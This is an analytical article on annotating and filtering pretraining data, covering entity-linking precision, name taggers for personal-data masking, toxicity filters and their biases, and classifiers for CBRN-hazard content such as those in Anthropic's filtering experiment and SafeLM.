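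The tags on the Josh Allen article come from all three sources. A hyperlink identifies the first "Buffalo Bills", and Maverick groups that name with "the team" and a later "Buffalo", so those two mentions get the same record. The "Buffalo" that means the city isn't in that group, and ReFinED links it.

Gottesman and colleagues compared LMEnt's index with ordinary text search for 1,000 entities. They retrieved passages about each entity and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether up to 100 of them mentioned it. LMEnt's precision stayed at 97% or higher as they retrieved more passages, while the precision of a case-sensitive search for the entity's main name fell to 84%. A search that ignored case and included alternative names fell to 27%. Alternative names can match the wrong entity, as with "City of Light", which is listed for Buffalo but is also a common nickname for Paris. LMEnt also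 found more correct passages than the text searches for 66% to 80% of the entities, depending on the search method.

The 97% figure applies to passages, not individual tags. The researchers checked up to three mentions per passage, starting with the highest-scoring. They counted the passage as correct if any mention was tagged correctly, so a passage with one correct tag and two wrong ones would pass.

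The test also provides little evidence about coreference, the largest source of mentions. Gemini saw only a short window of text around each mention, and its instructions required the entity's name or a recognisable part of it, so a correct link from "his" to Donald Trump would usually fail. Removing coreference from the index hardly changed the results, which Gottesman and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of judging such mentions.

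They also checked 112 retrieved mentions by hand and found three errors, or 2.7%:

| Text | What it refers to | Record LMEnt assigned | ReFinED score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ansikte mot ansikte" | A work by the composer Massimo Di Gesu | A 1976 film by Ingmar Bergman | 0.96 |
| "March Ahead" | The slogan of a political movement in Bangladesh | A 1929 musical, *Happy End* | 0.93 |
| "George Kilroy" | A member of an outlaw gang | A science-fiction story, "The Message" | 0.91 |

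With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 8%. If 2.7% held for all 400 million mentions, about 11 million would be wrong. All three errors scored above 0.9, so raising the threshold to 0.8 would not have removed any of them. A high threshold therefore won't remove this kind of mistake, but the three errors don't prove that the scores are miscalibrated, because well-calibrated scores would also produce a few errors above 0.9.

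### Can the three scores be averaged?

LMEnt ranks its search results by a weighted average of three scores that mean different things. A zero can be especially misleading. A hyperlink score of 0 means only that no editor linked the mention, and Wikipedia's guidelines recommend linking only the first mention in an article. The average depends heavily on how many sources found the mention. For example, with equal weights, a mention that only ReFinED found, with a score of 0.98, would average 0.33.

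The coreference score is even less like a probability. In the paper's appendix, Gottesman and colleagues split it into two parts, one of which measures how much of a mention's text overlaps with a linked name in its group. For "the hospital" and "John R. Oishei Children's Hospital", the formula gives less than 0.4, although the match is correct.

The other part adds up the support for each record across the group, then converts the totals into shares:

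share for record A = exp(support for A) / sum of exp(support) over all records in the group

If the group has only one candidate record, its share is always 1, even if its only support is a doubtful link. With two candidates, the shares depend on the difference between the totals, so the leading candidate's share grows with the length of the document. If three mentions fully support the team and one supports the city, the team's share is e³ / (e³ + e¹), or 0.88. In an article ten times as long, with 30 mentions for the team and 10 for the city, it's practically 1, although the proportions are the same.

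The sources aren't independent either, because coreference scores are built from hyperlink and ReFinED scores. For "George Kilroy", ReFinED's score and the text-overlap score were both 0.91. The overlap score can only repeat a link that another source has already made, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

*Towards Zero-resource Cross-lingual Entity Linking* (2019) deals with a similar problem by rescaling one model's scores before averaging them with another's. For each mention, the candidates' new scores add up to 1:

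new score = exp(γ × old score) / sum of exp(γ × old score) over all candidates

This puts the scores on the same scale but doesn't calibrate them. The constant γ controls how strongly the formula favours the top candidate, and a poor choice would make all the scores too confident or too cautious. To make the sources comparable, developers would need to label a sample from each and check how often links with a given score are correct. Even then, the average would count the same evidence twice wherever coreference repeats a ReFinED link.

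The averages are still good enough to find relevant passages, which is what LMEnt uses them for. In a trial with 60 entities, the top-ranked passage was correct about 95% of the time, and precision over the first 100 passages was 98%. So the passages with the highest averages weren't noticeably more reliable than those further down. Raising the threshold for the ReFinED and coreference scores from 0.4 to 0.8 didn't change precision over the first 100 passages. Perhaps few mentions score in that range, or scores within it are only weakly related to accuracy.

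### From Wikipedia to the web

Wikipedia is unusually easy to tag. Editors have already linked 115 million mentions by hand, and those links also help identify coreference groups. Most web pages have no such links. Ayoola and colleagues also trained ReFinED on about 100 million mentions from Wikipedia, so LMEnt ran it on text much like its training data, and probably on many of the same articles.

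ReFinED does worse on text from outside Wikipedia. When the mentions were supplied, the version trained only on Wikipedia had an F1 of 88.7% on Wikipedia articles and 77.8% on web pages. When it had to find the mentions too, its F1 was 65.0% on one set of Wikipedia text, 49.0% on tweets and 40.1% on a set of short news texts. Missing labels probably explain part of the gap in the second test. In the web-page dataset that Ding and colleagues checked, the original labels covered 11,154 mentions, while one automatic linker found 23,114.

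Gottesman and colleagues think entity linking alone works well enough to try on sources without hyperlinks, but their precision figures come only from Wikipedia. A developer who tags a web corpus should expect more errors than the 97% suggests, and can only find out how many more by checking tags from that corpus.

### Which entities taggers get wrong

Entity taggers make more errors on some entities than others, so their errors can bias tag counts rather than just add noise. This matters when researchers use those counts to explain what a model knows.

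Taggers can mistake an obscure entity for a well-known one with the same name. Part of the cause is the popularity signal that both Spotlight and ReFinED use. When Ayoola and colleagues removed it from ReFinED and tested the result on two news datasets, F1 fell from 91.8% to 86.0% on the one with many popular entities and rose from 91.6% to 92.8% on the one with more rare entities. The rise amounts to only about three mentions, so it's weak evidence, but the fall shows why developers keep the signal. It helps with most mentions because most are of popular things. But in Mendes and colleagues' test, a tagger that always chose the most common meaning would have mislabelled 45% of the ambiguous links.

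Taggers make a different kind of error when the right record doesn't exist. Standard benchmarks mostly ignore such cases, but Ayoola and colleagues met them often when they ran ReFinED on a billion web pages. The model linked too many mentions, so they had to train it on examples where the right answer was missing from the list of candidates. The three LMEnt errors look like the same problem, since a minor composition, a slogan and an outlaw may well have no records of their own.

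Taggers also leave many mentions unlinked. Broscheit's model could choose only from the 700,000 most frequent of Wikipedia's roughly 6 million entities. Of 100 errors Broscheit examined, 57 were missing predictions, often for infrequent entities, and only 3 were purely mistakes about where a name began or ended. Another 12 were errors in the test labels.

An entity that is new to the model need not be a problem if it has a record. ReFinED can link to entities that never appeared in its training data because it uses their descriptions. In one test, it was right for 68.2% of unseen entities and 61.6% of seen ones, partly because the right record was more often on the candidate list for the unseen ones. But developers can't rely on low confidence scores to identify unfamiliar names. In Chaganti's tests, the small GLiNER model's average confidence in a document was not significantly related to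 the share of names absent from the training data.

Accuracy depends heavily on language. *Towards Zero-resource Cross-lingual Entity Linking* found that for most languages with few digital resources, existing methods put the right record on the candidate list less than 60% of the time, so even perfect disambiguation would miss more than 40% of mentions. Those figures are from 2019, and newer systems may do better. Ayoola and colleagues tested ReFinED only in English and say they can't guarantee its accuracy in other languages.

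These results are about languages, not the origins of names. A tagger might also miss Nigerian or Vietnamese names in English text more often than British ones. An overall F1 score doesn't measure this difference, so developers would have to compare recall for names of different origins in similar sentences.

### Taggers that find personal data

Some developers use taggers to find personal data and mask it before training. Email addresses and phone numbers have regular forms that simple patterns can match, but people's names generally need a name recogniser. Chaganti measured F1 for person names with several small models that run on a laptop:

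| Model | Newswire | User-written posts |
|---|---|---|
| spaCy (small) | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| GLiNER-small | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| GLiNER-large | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.91 | 0.70 |

Every model did much worse on user-written posts, which are closer to forum pages and comments on the web. F1 is a poor guide to how much personal data remains. At an F1 of 0.71, recall could be anywhere from about 55% to 100%, depending on precision. Chaganti also counted a name as correct only if the model marked its exact boundaries, so marking only "Allen" in "Josh Allen" counted as a failure, even though it would mask half the name.

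Chaganti reports the precision and recall of a panel of three large models that labelled names of people, organisations and other entities in 93 long articles. An entity counted if at least two models agreed on it. Measured against hand-corrected labels, the panel's precision was 98.7% and its recall was 91.9%. Both figures are probably too high, because the hand-corrected labels started from the panel's output.

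Even a tagger that catches 91.9% of names would leave many exposed. If an article mentions someone ten times and the tagger has that chance of catching each mention, independently of the others, it catches all ten only 43% of the time. In practice the misses are likely to cluster, so that a tagger repeatedly overlooks some people's names and finds others every time.

The panel is too expensive to run on a whole pretraining corpus, and even the small models may be. On Chaganti's laptop, GLiNER-large took about four seconds per long article and the small spaCy model about a tenth of a second. At those speeds, one laptop would need roughly 400 years to tag the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's mix with GLiNER-large and 11 years with spaCy, if the documents were of similar length. Developers can use many faster machines, but spaCy's speed is still a reason to choose it, even though its F1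 on user-written posts is less than half of GLiNER-large's.

Small generative models can also fail to finish a valid list of names. Qwen3-0.6B failed 27% of the time on the long articles, and a larger output limit barely helped. A masking pipeline that treated a failed list as an empty one would leave every name in those articles unmasked.

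## Toxicity filters and the text they wrongly remove or keep

Toxicity labels depend more on the reader than entity tags do. People can check an entity tag against a fact, because "Buffalo" in a given sentence means either the city or the team. Developers have also designed toxicity filters to catch quite different things, such as sexual words, racial slurs, or comments that would make someone leave a conversation.

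### Word lists

The best-studied word list is the one used to filter C4, a web corpus on which Google trained its T5 language models. C4's creators deleted every page that contained any word from a public list of obscene terms, known to researchers as the Shutterstock list after the stock-image company where it originated. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) report in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that the list was first used to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. A wrong match in C4 removes a whole page, whereas in autocomplete the user can still type the word.

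The list removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or 7.6%. Those pages held 21% of the tokens, because they averaged about 1,400 tokens each and the remaining pages about 430. A longer page is more likely to contain a listed word.

Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics. The other 69% of pages were not necessarily harmless, since a hateful page about politics would probably be grouped with other political pages. In a hand check of 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were inoffensive or non-sexual, so most of that small sample did contain what the list was meant to remove.

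The list also removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Only 0.07% of the remaining pages, roughly 255,000, were in African American English. The exact rates are uncertain because Dodge and colleagues assigned the dialects with a model trained on tweets, which could mistake slangy or sexual web text for a dialect. But it would take a lot of such mistakes to explain a gap this large.

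Filtering with Hatebase, a list of slurs, produces different errors. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran a trimmed version of the list on web text, and its five most frequent matches were "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white". "Married to" would match a wedding announcement, and "of white" would match the phrase "a glass of white wine".

### Classifiers trained on comments

Trained classifiers can weigh several words at once. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes two fastText classifiers that the Allen Institute for AI built for the corpus of the same name, which it used to train its first Olmo models. The institute trained both classifiers on the Jigsaw dataset, which contains comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that crowdworkers had marked with any of six labels: toxic, severe toxic, threat, insult, obscene and identity hate.

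The team used these labels to train two yes-or-no classifiers. For the "hate" classifier, the positive examples were comments with any label, except those marked only as obscene. For the "NSFW" ("not safe for work") classifier, they were all comments marked obscene, so it learned to find obscene abuse rather than sexual text in general. The pipeline scores each sentence separately and deletes those that score above a threshold.

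HateBERT, a larger neural classifier, is a version of BERT trained further on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. It still needs labelled examples to learn what to flag.

Perspective API, an online service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores text for toxicity and, separately, for threats, profanity, identity attacks and other attributes. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Google used the service for its Gopher and Gemini models, as Stranisci and Hardmeier note. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will end on December 31, 2026, after which nobody can rerun a filter that depends on it.

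### Dolma's two thresholds

Soldaini and colleagues compared two thresholds for their fastText classifiers:

| Threshold | Share of text removed |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.5% to 7.3% |
| 0.0004 | 29.1% to 34.9% |

The lower threshold generally produced better small test models, but the team chose 0.4 to keep enough text. The corpus's datasheet gives a different figure for the 0.4 threshold, 1.01% of the data, which may be based on a different unit or part of the corpus.

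The team saw that scores piled up near 0 and 1, so it picked 0.0004 to mean "anything noticeably above zero" rather than as a probability. If the scores were calibrated, a sentence that scored 0.0004 would have a 1 in 2,500 chance of being toxic, and few developers would delete it on those odds. For Reddit comments, the team judged that any threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 would have much the same effect. But roughly a quarter of the web text scored between 0.0004 and 0.4, so the choice between those two thresholds affected far more text than the filter removed.

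### From short comments to long pages

These classifiers learned from short remarks that people addressed to each other. Web pages contain recipes, court rulings and medical advice, where a word that signals abuse in an argument may be ordinary. For example, the Dolma classifier flagged a sentence about scraping rough skin to examine the inside of a wart (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*).

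Comment datasets also contain accidental patterns. If most comments containing the word "gay" are insults, a classifier may learn to treat the word itself as evidence of abuse. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues showed that imbalances in Wikipedia comments can produce this kind of bias.

Scores can be far too high even on comments. *model based inference*, a research notebook on personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions, tested a classifier with an AUC of 0.98. Based on its average score, 6.9% of comments would be attacks, but the true rate was 0.95%. Its Brier score was 0.0104, slightly worse than the 0.0095 from scoring every comment 0. The scores were probably too high because the training set had a larger share of attacks than ordinary discussions do. The base rate would change again if the same classifier were used on web pages.

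Developers must then decide how scores for short pieces of text apply to a page. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences, independently of each other, and one flag deletes the page. A harmless page with n sentences is then deleted with probability

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 33% for 40 sentences and 87% for 200. Averaging has the opposite weakness. When Meta analysed the training data for Llama 2, it scored each line with a HateBERT classifier and averaged the scores over the document. A page with one line at 0.98 and 39 lines at 0.01 would average only 0.034. Dolma's pipeline avoids both problems by deleting single sentences, but this can remove a quoted insult and keep the reply to it, which then makes little sense.

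Toxicity labels depend on who assigns them. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, when Perspective rated content 90% likely to be toxic, only 50% of participants agreed that it was. The odds that a participant called a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high if the participant identified as LGBTQ+, other factors equal. A score calibrated to one group's ratings can therefore be miscalibrated for another group.

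### Seven filters on the same text

Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found eight approaches to keeping harmful text out of training data. Besides word lists and toxicity classifiers, these include blocking web addresses, choosing trusted sources, and filtering for quality. They found none of the eight in the reports on several models, including Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3. Recent reports tended to give less detail than earlier ones. The survey's newest models date from about 2024, so practice may have changed since.

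They then tested seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 documents. In each sample they identified about 128,000 mentions of people with known gender and origin. "Postcolonial" in their scheme covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the share of mentions that each filter would remove:

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Postcolonial women | Postcolonial men |
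|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective API | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| fastText (Dolma) | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality filter (Wikipedia) | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| Quality filter (OpenWebText) | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

The quality filters remove text that doesn't resemble Wikipedia or OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users recommended. They removed more mentions of men than of women. The toxicity filters nearly always removed more mentions of women. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that the filters always did, but Hatebase removed slightly more mentions of postcolonial men than of Western women. For Perspective, the gap between Western women and men is about five mentions per sample, so the threefold gap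 for fastText is stronger evidence.

The filters also flagged different sentences as harmful. The fastText classifier flagged 2,649, profanity-check 2,155 and Perspective 459. Perspective's count was low partly because of its high threshold of 0.8. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that fastText flagged.

### Unequal removal and unequal error

A higher removal rate for one group doesn't prove that the filter makes more mistakes about that group. The two are related by

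removal rate = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

where the false positive rate is the share of harmless sentences that the filter removes. Suppose a filter has 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate for two groups. If 1% of the sentences that mention the first group are toxic and 5% of those that mention the second, it removes 1.8% of the first set and 5.0% of the second. It treats harmless sentences identically in both cases, yet the removal rates differ almost threefold.

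A similar effect probably explains part of the gender gap. Among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the five most common in the full samples. For Western men, the five most common occupations were the same in the removed text and the full samples. Some of the removed text about women may therefore be what the filters were meant to catch. To measure how much of the gap is error, researchers would need to have people label sentences about each group, then compare the filters' false positive rates.

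Before releasing Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues checked their classifier for bias by running it on Reddit comments from forums for different countries. Flag rates differed by less than five percentage points between any two places, which they took as a sign of little or no bias. But five points can be a large difference for a filter that flags few comments. Flag rates of 4% for one country and 8% for another would pass this test, even though the second rate is twice the first. Comparing countries also can't reveal gaps between dialects within one country, where Dodge and colleagues found the largest differences in C4.

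### The 2026 audit

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues compared four pretraining filters with three guard models, which screen chatbot prompts and replies. They split text from 102,727 Common Crawl pages into 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged and 257,210 that none had.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two systems would reach by chance:

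κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two guard models, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, had a kappa of 0.60 with each other. Llama Guard 3 agreed less with them, at 0.34 and 0.30. Among the filters, the Shutterstock list, a crude list of sexual words, agreed most with the guard models, with kappas from 0.25 to 0.50. The other three filters, including two trained toxicity classifiers, agreed only weakly with any of the guard models. The list may have matched them better because so much of the flagged web text was sexual.

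The audit also reports how often each system flagged sentences that mentioned particular groups:

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Central American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 99.3% |
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 (guard) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge (guard) | 33.0% | 48.1% | 65.9% |
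| Qwen3Guard (guard) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 98.7% |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters and guard models flag marginalised groups too often. For transgender mentions, the table supports this only for the Shutterstock list and the guard models. Hatebase and the Dolma classifier flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, and HateBERT flagged almost nothing.

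Even the larger gaps are hard to interpret because, according to the audit's methods section, these rates cover only sentences that at least one filter had flagged. Suppose filters flag 100 of 1,000 sentences about one group and 50 of 1,000 about another, and the word list flags 48 of the first group's sentences and 38 of the second's for a sexual word. Among flagged sentences, the word list's rate is 48% for the first group and 76% for the second, even though it flags a larger share of all sentences about the first group (4.8% against 3.8%).

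However, the published rates don't quite fit that description. If every sentence had at least one flag, the four filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they add up to 77.3%. Some unflagged sentences must have entered the calculation, or the filters used different settings at different stages. Either way, the sample isn't ordinary web text. The Shutterstock list flagged almost half of the cisgender mentions in it, compared with at most 4.2% of mentions in any group in the earlier seven-filter test.

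The audit suggests that sentences about transgender people in this selected text contained sexual words more often. It can't show how much more often a filter would delete such sentences from a corpus, or how many of those deletions would be mistakes.

### Why are nearly all Central American mentions flagged?

The audit follows the United Nations scheme, which includes Mexico in Central America. Ordinary sentences about the whole region should include plenty of news, sport and travel, so it would be very surprising if 99.3% of them contained a sexual word.

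The way these sentences were selected could explain much of the Shutterstock word list's rate. The other three filters together flagged at most 8.7% of them. If every sentence had at least one flag, the Shutterstock list must have flagged at least 91.3%, whatever the typical web page about Central America is like. But the selection doesn't explain why two guard models also flagged almost all of the sentences. Their flags suggest that the sentences really were sexual, and perhaps that many came from a few similar adult pages.

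The audit doesn't give the number of Central American sentences, but a rate of 0.2% for Hatebase implies at least 400. That sounds like enough for a reliable estimate. The audit's confidence intervals for flag rates treat every sentence as independent, though, and sentences from one page tend to resemble each other. A standard correction estimates how many independent sentences they are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

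Here n is the number of sentences, m is the number per page, and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on sentences from the same page. If five pages supplied 90 sentences each and ρ were 0.9, the 450 sentences would carry about as much information as five or six independent ones. Stranisci and colleagues allowed for such clustering in their kappa intervals by resampling whole documents. Resampling whole documents for the flag rates too, after removing near-identical pages, would be a quick test of this explanation.

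Tagging errors could also create a cluster. Both studies found people's names with the spaCy name recogniser and took their gender and origin from Wikidata. If a common name on adult pages matched the Wikidata record of someone born in Honduras, the system would count each occurrence as a Central American mention. Stranisci and Hardmeier describe their version as spaCy's largest model, but the file they name is the small one, which did poorly on user-written posts in Chaganti's tests. Both studies also leave out named people who have no Wikidata record, which is most people.

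Random tagging errors would make groups' removal rates look more alike than they are. Suppose a text has equal numbers of mentions of men and women, a filter removes 1% of the mentions of men and 4% of those of women, and the tagger assigns a fifth of each to the wrong gender. The measured rates would be 1.6% and 3.4%, so a fourfold gap would shrink to about twofold. Errors that occur more often in sexual text could widen a gap or create one. The 2026 audit also matched words such as nationalities and gender terms, which doesn't require linking names but still requires interpreting the words correctly.

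### Would people keep the flagged text?

Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters had flagged and 91.3% of those that guard models had flagged.

These figures probably overstate the error rate across all flagged text, because the researchers oversampled sentences on which the systems disagreed. Suppose people would keep 95% of the sentences that only one system flags and 60% of those that most systems flag. They would then keep 88% of a sample in which four-fifths of the sentences are of the first kind, but only 77.5% of a corpus split equally between the two. Weighting the answers by how common each pattern of agreement is in all flagged text would correct for this.

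The students also disagreed with each other on 15% of the sentences, for a kappa of 0.46. If both chose removal about equally often, these numbers imply that each wanted to remove about 17% of the 500 sentences, and that they agreed on removing only about 9%. Removing a sentence only when both want it removed would keep about 91% of the sample, while removing it when either objects would keep about 76%.

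Their reasons show how hard the judgement was. One reason given for removing an advertisement for webcam performers was that it objectified sex workers, while one reason for keeping an advertisement for escorts in Hyderabad was that some sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. The researchers had asked about the harm of removing each text as well as the harm of keeping it, so a vote to keep a text didn't mean that it was harmless.

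Even with these corrections, human reviewers would probably keep most of the flagged sentences. That's a poor record, but the damage depends on how much text the filter removes. Perspective, at a threshold of 0.8, flagged about 0.1% of mentions in the seven-filter test. Even if nine in ten of those flags were wrong, a developer would lose very little harmless text. C4's word list deleted whole pages and removed 21% of the tokens, so it could do far more damage at the same error rate.

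### Harmful text that gets through

The argument for toxicity filtering is that the web contains a lot of abusive text, and ordinary quality filters don't remove it. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, the quality filter based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of those that a toxicity filter had flagged. The one based on OpenWebText kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. Because both kept flagged sentences at a higher rate than sentences overall, quality filtering alone would raise the flagged share of the corpus.

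Toxicity filters miss harmful text too. In the 2026 audit, each guard model classified between 3,921 and 10,800 of the 257,210 unflagged sentences as unsafe. Many of these classifications were for copyright, privacy or politics, which toxicity filters aren't designed to detect. A more relevant count is the 2,948 sentences that all four filters passed but MD-Judge put in its category for toxicity and harmful representation.

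That number depends on the accuracy of MD-Judge's verdicts. A false positive rate of just 1.15% would produce 2,948 wrong flags among that many sentences, so the true number of misses could be much lower. It could also be higher, since MD-Judge must also fail to flag some toxic text. At 20 seconds per sentence, a person could check all 2,948 in about two working days.

Dodge and colleagues point out that word lists can miss hatred expressed through innuendo, which need not contain any listed word, and they recommend against using such lists to filter web corpora. A trained classifier can in principle learn to detect innuendo, but only if its training examples include it and the labellers recognised it. Developers can also flag toxic text without deleting it immediately. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, Meta's Llama 3 team did this and used the information later in its pipeline. Keeping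 the text lets developers correct a bad threshold without crawling and processing the pages again.

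## How classifiers for hazardous content are trained and tested

Two linguistics students could decide whether to remove a rude sentence, though they sometimes disagreed. It is harder to decide whether a page on growing viruses would help someone build a weapon. The reviewer has to know which steps are difficult, which details are already in textbooks, and which would save an attacker months of work. Few people know all this, and their time is expensive.

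Hazardous pages are so rare that experts would have to read a huge number of ordinary ones to collect enough examples. A labelled collection of the web's most dangerous pages would itself be dangerous, so a developer who had one could hardly share it for others to test their filters on. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes getting good labels at scale as a critical challenge for data filtering.

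Developers therefore train and test their filters on substitutes, and each kind of substitute brings its own errors.

### Papers, synthetic documents and model labels

Scientific papers on dangerous pathogens are easy to collect as hazardous training examples and contain technical detail. But most are harmless, since researchers mainly study these pathogens to prevent and treat disease. If the harmless training examples are ordinary web pages, a classifier can also separate the two groups by style alone. It might then flag a paper on plant genetics and miss a forum post that explains a dangerous method in everyday words.

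A developer can instead have a language model write the examples. The model can produce as many documents as the developer wants, and nobody has to label them because the prompt determines whether each one is meant to be harmful. But the documents cover only what the prompts specify, and they are written in the model's own style. They tend to leave out what makes real pages hard to classify, such as leftover navigation menus, rambling comments, or a news report that names a nerve agent without explaining how to make it.

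When a language model labels the web pages used to train a classifier, the labels include the model's mistakes. For *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) asked several small models to rate web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). Llama 3.1 8B gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses because it supposedly suggested self-harm and exposure to radiation. Qwen 2.5 1.5B gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten, citing "illegal activity". The Llama models often gave a 4 or 5 to pages that both people and GPT-4o-mini had scored 0. Maini and colleagues noticed the problem and used a different model in their filter. A developer who didn't check the labels could easily train a classifier to repeat such mistakes.

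### Anthropic's 2025 experiment

Researchers at Anthropic built several filters for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They tested the filters on synthetic documents, then trained language models on filtered text to see how well the filters worked in practice. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe five kinds of classifier:

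- a small language model that the team fine-tuned on labelled harmful and harmless text
- a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a prompt that set out rules for what counts as harmful (the team tried two sets of rules)
- a pair of models, one general and one specialised in harmful CBRN text, which flags a document if the specialised model predicts its words much better than the general one does
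- a fastText classifier
- a list of names connected with CBRN harm, which scores a document by how densely those names occur

The team had no labelled documents for testing, so it generated some. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual training to refuse produced the harmful ones by answering CBRN questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help with attacks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

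The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest F1 (0.96), and the small fine-tuned model came second (0.94). The team left the name list out of this comparison because it was meant to catch only some kinds of harm.

Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over a whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the team ran the small model on everything and tried two additions. One also used the name list to flag documents. In the other, the prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged documents in a second step, presumably those the small model had flagged.

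The team then trained pairs of language models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on the same number of unfiltered documents, and tested them on WMDP. The name list made no consistent difference. The second step used the classifier with the highest F1, but it made the filter worse. Models trained on text filtered with both steps did slightly better on WMDP than models trained on unfiltered text.

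If the second step can only clear documents that the first step flagged, the combined filter removes less text than the small model alone, which explains part of this result. But removing less text should bring the WMDP score back towards its unfiltered level, not above it. The slight rise above that level may be chance, because the team's main accuracy figures have a margin of 0.4 percentage points, which is about 5% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing.

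Chen and colleagues suggest that their test was misleading because real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones (distribution shift). They add that harm may be too subtle to define in a simple prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn from examples. Similarly, OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform its guard model, which reasons from a written policy.

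The synthetic test was also too easy. The harmful and harmless documents were a chatbot's answers to questions from two different exams, so a classifier could do well just by recognising WMDP's topics. They included no news reports, chemical safety sheets or forum arguments, so a difference of 0.02 in F1 on them is a weak reason to prefer one classifier. The team used WMDP both to generate the harmful documents and to test the trained models, so the test should at least have suited this experiment, but it still led them to choose the wrong classifier.

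The team chose the small model alone. With a threshold of 0.939, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's lead over guessing:

1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 1 − 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33

If the margins of 0.4 points are standard errors, the true reduction could plausibly be between 22% and 44%. The team found no significant drop in its tests of useful abilities at that threshold, though the mathematics results were noisy. The unfiltered model also had little dangerous knowledge, so it is hard to predict how filtering would affect a more capable one.

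The team chose a threshold of 0.939 by comparing models trained with different thresholds. This method works even if the scores are miscalibrated, but it takes a lot of compute because each threshold requires training another model.

The researchers also read samples of flagged documents and found that these matched what the filter was supposed to remove. This is encouraging evidence of precision on real text, but the researchers don't give a count. Reading flagged documents also can't show what the filter missed.

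### How SafeLM's makers tested their classifier

Maini and colleagues built a broader filter for SafeLM, their small language model, and released one of its classifiers. The classifier scores text from 0 to 5 for severity, and the score isn't a probability. The scale covers swearing, hate, risky financial advice and weapons. A 5 can mean hate speech, a violent threat, instructions for a crime, or publishing someone's personal data without consent.

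The team treated GPT-4o-mini's scores on web pages as the correct answers. Most of these pages scored 0, so the team added 9,000 toxic texts to 30,000 web pages. The toxic texts came from the forum 4chan, the Jigsaw comments and ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated hate speech. When training the larger classifiers, including the released one, the team gave 100 times as much weight to errors on texts that scored above 0 as to errors on safe texts.

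This raises the base rate of unsafe text. Even if only the 9,000 added texts scored above 0, the weighting has the same effect as training on 30 unsafe texts for every safe one. A classifier trained this way will probably flag too much ordinary web text. Maini and colleagues accepted the tradeoff because they wanted to miss as little unsafe text as possible.

They tested several classifiers on other web pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored. "Combined filter" is the pair of classifiers they used for SafeLM, which takes the higher of the two scores:

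| Classifier | F1, averaged over the six scores | Recall, pages scored 1 or higher | Recall, pages scored 3 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released classifier | 0.45 | 89% | 66% |
| Combined filter | 0.36 | 95% | 75% |
| Llama Guard 3 (guard) | – | 10% | 26% |
| Profanity checker | – | 3% | 9% |

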